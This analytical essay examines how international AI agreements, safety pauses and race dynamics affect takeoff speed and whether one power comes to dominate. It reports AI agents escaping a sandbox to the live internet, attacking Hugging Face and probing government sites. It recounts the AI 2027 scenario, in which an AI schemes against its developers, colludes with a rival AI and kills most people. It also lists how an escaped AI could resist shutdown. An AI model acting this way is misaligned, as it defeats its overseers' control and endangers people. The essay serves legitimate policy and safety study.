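Forethought uses Intelsat to show that states can set up a joint project quickly. But the first, temporary agreements came two years after the American law that committed the country to a global system, and the permanent agreements took four years to negotiate and bring into force, from 1969 to 1973. The United States had also made the first round easier by negotiating only with a small group of allies and keeping the United Nations out.

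A deal that includes China would probably be harder to reach. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the parts of the plan that would attract Beijing, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment.

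States must also be able to check compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, finds that rules on data centres could be verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. One scheme would install monitoring hardware in data centres and build another data centre, trusted by all sides, to analyse sensitive records without revealing them. Kokotajlo's team thinks the technology for its plan would take one to two years to get ready. In 2026 the American think tank IFP was still recommending that government and industry build prototypes and a fully verifiable data centre.

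If negotiators and engineers work at the same time, need two years, and start on the first day of a six-month takeoff, they will finish eighteen months after it ends. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. On that timeline, even talks as quick as Intelsat's would have to begin almost immediately.

Kokotajlo expects cooperation to look more like the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War than like a treaty conference. Hundreds of officials on each side would be in constant contact, which could save months of negotiation, but someone would still have to make and install the monitoring hardware.

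### Agreements that change the speed

States could avoid this deadline by agreeing to slow down first. In another note, Forethought proposes that the United States pause frontier development for a month once AI crosses a set threshold, and invite other countries to draft treaties during the pause. A month would be enough only if most of the drafting were already done or the pause could be extended. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it. Much of China's progress builds on American progress, so he expects American restrictions to slow both countries.

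If the pause holds, the agreement determines the takeoff speed. In AI 2040, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Other agreements could speed up part of the process. Forethought expects the larger training runs in its proposed project to bring AGI sooner, and accepts this because the project could then slow down at the most dangerous stage. If an agreement collapses, takeoff could also be faster than it would have been without one. Kokotajlo warns that computing power would keep growing during a deal, so developers who resumed racing might have ten or even a hundred times as much.

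This makes it harder to measure the effect of speed on polarity. Suppose that without a deal, fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely and the chance of unipolarity is 50% in both, so speed has no effect. Now add a 20% chance of a deal that always slows the takeoff, with a 5% chance of unipolarity if the deal keeps several developers and 95% if it creates a single project.

| | Unipolar after a fast takeoff | Unipolar after a slow takeoff |
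|---|---|---|
| No deal possible | 50% | 50% |
| Possible deal keeps several developers | 50% | 35% |
| Possible deal creates a single project | 50% | 65% |

The agreement produces the whole difference in both the second and third rows. A forecaster who looked only at speed would mistakenly think that slow takeoffs prevent unipolarity in the second row and cause it in the third.

### Hidden projects

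Any ban gives its members a reason to cheat. Kokotajlo's team estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and assumes that a rival hides the other 1.5% and uses them to build dangerous military AI. It calculates that this hidden project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. Inspectors therefore don't need to find every violator, but the deal must achieve its purpose before the undetected ones catch up.

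Better algorithms could shorten that period. RAND's figure for software progress implies that the computation needed for a given ability falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would take about 10²⁴ in five years. Progress would probably be slower under a ban, but open publication would give the hidden project everyone else's discoveries. Hausenloy and colleagues would respond by lowering the limit over time. That works until an ordinary university's computers can train dangerous models, because inspectors would then have far too many places to search.

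A joint project might also leak. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thinks it would be hard, if not impossible, for a multilateral project to stop its technology from spreading. Forethought concedes that involving more governments could make secrets harder to keep. Splitting the encrypted weights among the founders would help prevent theft of the model but wouldn't protect the ideas behind it.

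### Withdrawal by a member

Arms control agreements often don't last. Russia and the United States limited their nuclear arsenals for decades under START and its successor, New START, but New START was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

The United States would be the most dangerous member for Forethought's project to lose, because it would have half of the data centres on its territory and probably most of the engineers. The kill switches and divided weights are meant to stop it from leaving with the AI, but they might only delay it, because engineers who had trained the model once could train it again on American chips. The other founders would have to use the delay to rebuild their own capacity or force the United States back into the project.

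To make withdrawal pointless, AI 2040 proposes that if the deal broke down, the parties would destroy the data centres built since it began, so that nobody could race with the extra computing power. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay with replies by Kokotajlo, doubts that governments would accept this. Its author argues in the discussion that a country whose economy depended less on AI chips could trigger the destruction to gain an advantage over its rival. Experts also might never agree on whether someone had started a dangerous takeoff, whereas radar can confirm a missile launch.

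### Capture by the members

A member that stays could instead take control of the project from within. Forethought tries to prevent this by requiring two thirds of the votes, and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, for major decisions such as what values to give the AI and when to release its weights. But if companies bought the entire 23% of shares on sale and only the other 77% counted in votes, the United States could meet the first requirement alone, with 52/77, or 67.5%, of the votes. It would still need five of the other eight founders to meet the second, but the draft treaty attached to the proposal omits that requirement.

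Forethought also wants the arrangement to be temporary, with a permanent one to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. When Intelsat was renegotiated, the permanent agreements reduced American influence by capping the US share of votes at 40%. But everyone had expected America's technological dominance to fade. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might be less willing to accept such terms if its dominance were growing. After a fast takeoff, whoever controlled the project could refuse to renegotiate.

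AI 2040 has no central body to capture, but it also has no formal way to settle disputes. At one point in the scenario, American and Chinese regulators disagree about a Chinese company's method for letting models learn on the job. The two presidents bargain and threaten until China agrees to a ban that also applies to the United States. The critical essay argues that governments won't give each other the power to wreck their economies without clearer rules. Kokotajlo replied that his team would welcome a better procedure, and that transparency would be a significant improvement even without one.

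The essay also warns that monitoring the data centres could let governments read almost everything people do with AI. Kokotajlo thinks the other options are worse, because his plan would give leading AI to more companies in more countries and let the public see how developers train it. But another commenter argues that governments able to carry out the plan would always benefit from dropping the parts that protect everyone else.

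## Safety pauses in 2026 and what alignment costs a leader

A treaty could slow every developer at once, but a developer that slows down alone may give up its lead. OpenAI took that risk more than once in 2026.

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the company's network filters, reached the live internet and got access to a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools, until it could confirm the fix and test its defences further. The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

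Condon (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was the company's second halt in three months. The first followed a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. During that halt, OpenAI went two weeks without reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research".

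It is hard to tell whether OpenAI's September pause helped its rivals. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic didn't stop in August, because it thought the safeguards in its own risk report were enough. Anthropic's best model was five points ahead of OpenAI's in October, but the lead among American developers had changed hands before without anyone pausing. The pause could have delayed OpenAI by at most 11 days, about an eighth of the three-month American lead over China. The actual delay was probably shorter, since the pause didn't cover less capable models.

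### Promises to slow down

On July 28, more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for a slowdown so that safety work could keep up.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed this in November with an outline for legislation. One of its proposals is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend, before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve future models. Amodei still rejects a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

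Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the wait. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its safeguards fell too far behind its models' abilities. In June it supported a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision as one reason.

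Amodei responds to such criticism by saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it sometimes has, but objects that a safety-minded company in the lead also pushes everyone else to go faster.

### How much lead a delay uses up

Amodei calls a six-week delay to a pretraining run "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues while the pretraining run waits. Amodei may be right about the commercial cost, since customers could get the next model six weeks later, but Lifland's estimate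 matters more in a contest over dominance.

Waiting periods cause more delay because they slow the feedback loop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is absurdly short. If, as Häggström supposes for illustration, six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from the most dangerous abilities, six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. But Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate a total delay of just 37 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

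The table applies these estimates to a leader that is 93 days ahead of a rival that takes no precautions.

| Precaution | Estimated delay | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks late | 2–3 days | about 90 days |
| 14-day wait for each model | 37 days | 56 days |
| 60-day wait for each model | 126 days | rival 33 days ahead |

All three delays come from versions of the same takeoff model, built by Lifland's organisation, so they don't confirm one another. They also probably overstate the loss to China, since Chinese developers learn from American models and would slow somewhat too. If Congress imposed the 60-day wait on every American company, the order among those companies might not change.

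Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and supports stricter chip controls to slow China. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate with China.

President Trump draws the opposite conclusion from the American lead. After the September incidents he said the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay ahead.

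### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the standard model of developers who trade safety for speed. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

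Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. That gamble is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The follower therefore holds back as long as

s ≤ Δ / e.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity (e) of 0.5, the leader can give its AI a 40% chance of being safe and still win. If the teams consider defeat as bad as disaster, e is 1 and the chance drops to 20%. If its lead is as large as e, the leader can choose complete safety and still win.

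Extra teams can add to the danger, partly because the best two are then likely to be closer together. Information about rivals also adds to it, because a leader that can see a rival just behind it cuts its precautions to stay in front. Teams that don't know where they stand have less reason to do so.

Takeoff speed isn't in the model, but it could affect Δ. If AI advances ten times as fast as today, a three-month lead amounts to ten times as much capability. That gives the leader much more room for safety work only if the capability it gives up to make its AI safe stays the same. If making an AI safe takes three months of human work however fast AI advances, the leader also gives up ten times as much capability and is no better off.

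### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

In *Racing to the Precipice*, disaster is worth 0, which is no worse than a rival's safe victory when enmity is at its maximum. Edward Roussel and colleagues remove this limit in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, where losing control can cost a state more than winning safely would gain it. Two states each choose to race or to pause. Four variables determine their choices:

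- The capability gap is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of lost control, C, is a multiple of the value of winning safely.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how weakly the capability gap predicts who wins.

The game has four possible outcomes. In "Safe Harmony", both states pause because neither considers racing worth the danger. In "Preemption", both race because the fear of being overtaken outweighs the risk of disaster. In "Trust", each state pauses if it is confident that the other will, but races if it expects the other to race. In "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

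The published formulas give the following thresholds when W is 1 and σ is 0.1.

| Cost of lost control | States level | Frontrunner 90% likely to win an equal race |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.0 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 1.0 to 1.6 | Preemption | Subversion |
| 1.6 to 3.7 | Trust | Subversion |
| 3.7 to 8.9 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| Above 8.9 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

Subversion requires a clear frontrunner. In the right-hand column, the frontrunner is 0.22 ahead on the game's scale, and pausing cuts that lead by 0.15, or about two thirds. Its chance of winning drops from 90% to 67%, but the chance of catastrophe also drops, from 15% to 5%, because catastrophe now requires the laggard to win and then lose control. The remaining 28% is the chance that the laggard wins safely. The frontrunner accepts this trade-off if it thinks losing control would be, say, twice as bad as winning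 safely would be good. The laggard races because its chance of winning would otherwise be only 10%.

These results depend on an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe if the winner raced. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers, including one in which between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. They acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain. The assumed risk sets both the danger of racing and the speed that racing gains. If it were 5% instead of 15%, two evenly matched states would need to rate the harm of losing control at 2.9, rather than 1.6, before a mutual pause could hold.

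The game can't show whether a pause keeps several powers in place, because it ends as soon as one state builds superintelligence, and when W is 1 the winner takes everything. It also allows only one move. A real frontrunner could pause, notice that the laggard was catching up and resume development.

### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in 2025, follows the consequences of a pause further. Its two endings share a history up to October 2027. By then a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has AIs doing its research and is about two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best model, Agent-4, is working against them, and a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using it.

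In the "race" ending, they do. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, and this successor wins the American government's trust. China's AI is also misaligned. The two AIs negotiate a supposed peace treaty and design a new AI, Consensus-1, which takes over from both of them and kills almost everyone in 2030.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, confirms that it is misaligned and shuts it down. OpenBrain goes back to weaker models whose reasoning people can read. To make up for lost time, the president forces other American companies to hand over most of their computing power, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain then builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee. China's AI, still misaligned, secretly betrays its own government in exchange for resources in distant space. The Chinese government later falls, and a world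 government emerges that the United States effectively controls.

Both endings are unipolar, but using the lead to work on safety leaves a small group of Americans in power instead of an AI. Takeoff is fast in both, so they suggest that restraint doesn't necessarily preserve several powers, even when it succeeds.

AI 2027 is a constructed scenario, and its slowdown works largely because the government merges the American projects. Without the extra computing power from the merger, two months might not have been enough time to replace Agent-4, and DeepCent's AI could have finished first and become the sole pole despite the American pause.

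### One escaped AI or several

Consensus-1 illustrates how losing control could itself produce a single pole. Rendall and colleagues describe other ways an escaped superintelligence could gain power. It could spread copies of itself over the internet, persuade people not to shut it down, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. It might also send its code to weak foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world.

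If several governments ran copies of one AI and the copies cooperated, the world might look multipolar even though AIs with the same goals controlled all of it. Under the definition used here, the copies would count as one pole once no government could stop them, but as several if they developed conflicting goals and could check one another.

Several AI poles could also emerge if several developers lost control of their AIs at about the same time. This is plausible while the leading American companies are only weeks apart and use similar methods. One of these AIs might then defeat the rest, depending on its lead and on the balance between attack and defence, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model. The AIs might also merge, as they do in *AI 2027*.

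A careful leader can reduce the chance that its own AI escapes, but it can't make its rivals careful. Rendall and colleagues argue that unsafe AI is quicker and easier to build than safe AI, so a developer that ignores safety may finish first. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, including some whose developers dismissed the danger. They add that a well-aligned AI might not stay that way if it had to compete with powerful misaligned ones.

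Rendall and colleagues also doubt Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead long enough that some of that time can be spent on safety. Trying to build the lead could provoke China to race or attack, and a government that gets ahead might not use its lead for safety.

### Whether faster takeoffs make safety more expensive

Let S be the time that the leader spends on alignment and its rival doesn't. If the rival can resist from the start of its own takeoff, the leader becomes dominant only if

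L − S > T + C.

If S is greater than L, the rival moves ahead and can become dominant once S − L is greater than T + C. The table shows the result for a leader that starts three months ahead, assuming that nobody interferes and that whoever can become dominant does.

| Extra time spent on alignment | Takeoff and conversion take 2 months | Takeoff and conversion take 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leader dominates | Nobody dominates |
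| Half a month | Leader dominates | Nobody dominates |
| 2 months | Nobody dominates | Nobody dominates |
| 6 months | Rival dominates | Nobody dominates |

Alignment cost changes the outcome only in the fast column, because in the slow column nobody is far enough ahead to dominate. It therefore can't replace speed as an explanation when leads are short. But among fast takeoffs, it can determine whether one actor dominates and which one. In the bottom row, the rival has skipped the safety work, so its victory may well end with an AI in charge.

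Whether S itself grows with speed depends on the kind of precaution. Precautions that use a fixed share of computing power set a developer back by less time as AI progress speeds up. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If that applied to everything OpenAI ran, the formula used earlier for mergers would put the loss at about 1.6 months when effective compute doubles every six months, and about eight days when it doubles every month.

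A 60-day waiting period doesn't shrink in this way, so it takes up a larger share of a fast takeoff than of a slow one, and the leader gives up more progress while it waits. The wait is meant to have this effect, since a rule that applied to every developer would slow the takeoff itself.

The research needed to make a superintelligence safe may take up more of a leader's time than any other safety measure, and nobody knows how a faster takeoff would change that. AI could do much of the research, and OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. In that case, a faster takeoff would speed up safety research too. Lifland doubts that, even with this help, developers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. If he is right, no current lead is long enough to complete that research, and a leader that insisted on finishing it first would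 have to get its rivals to wait as well.
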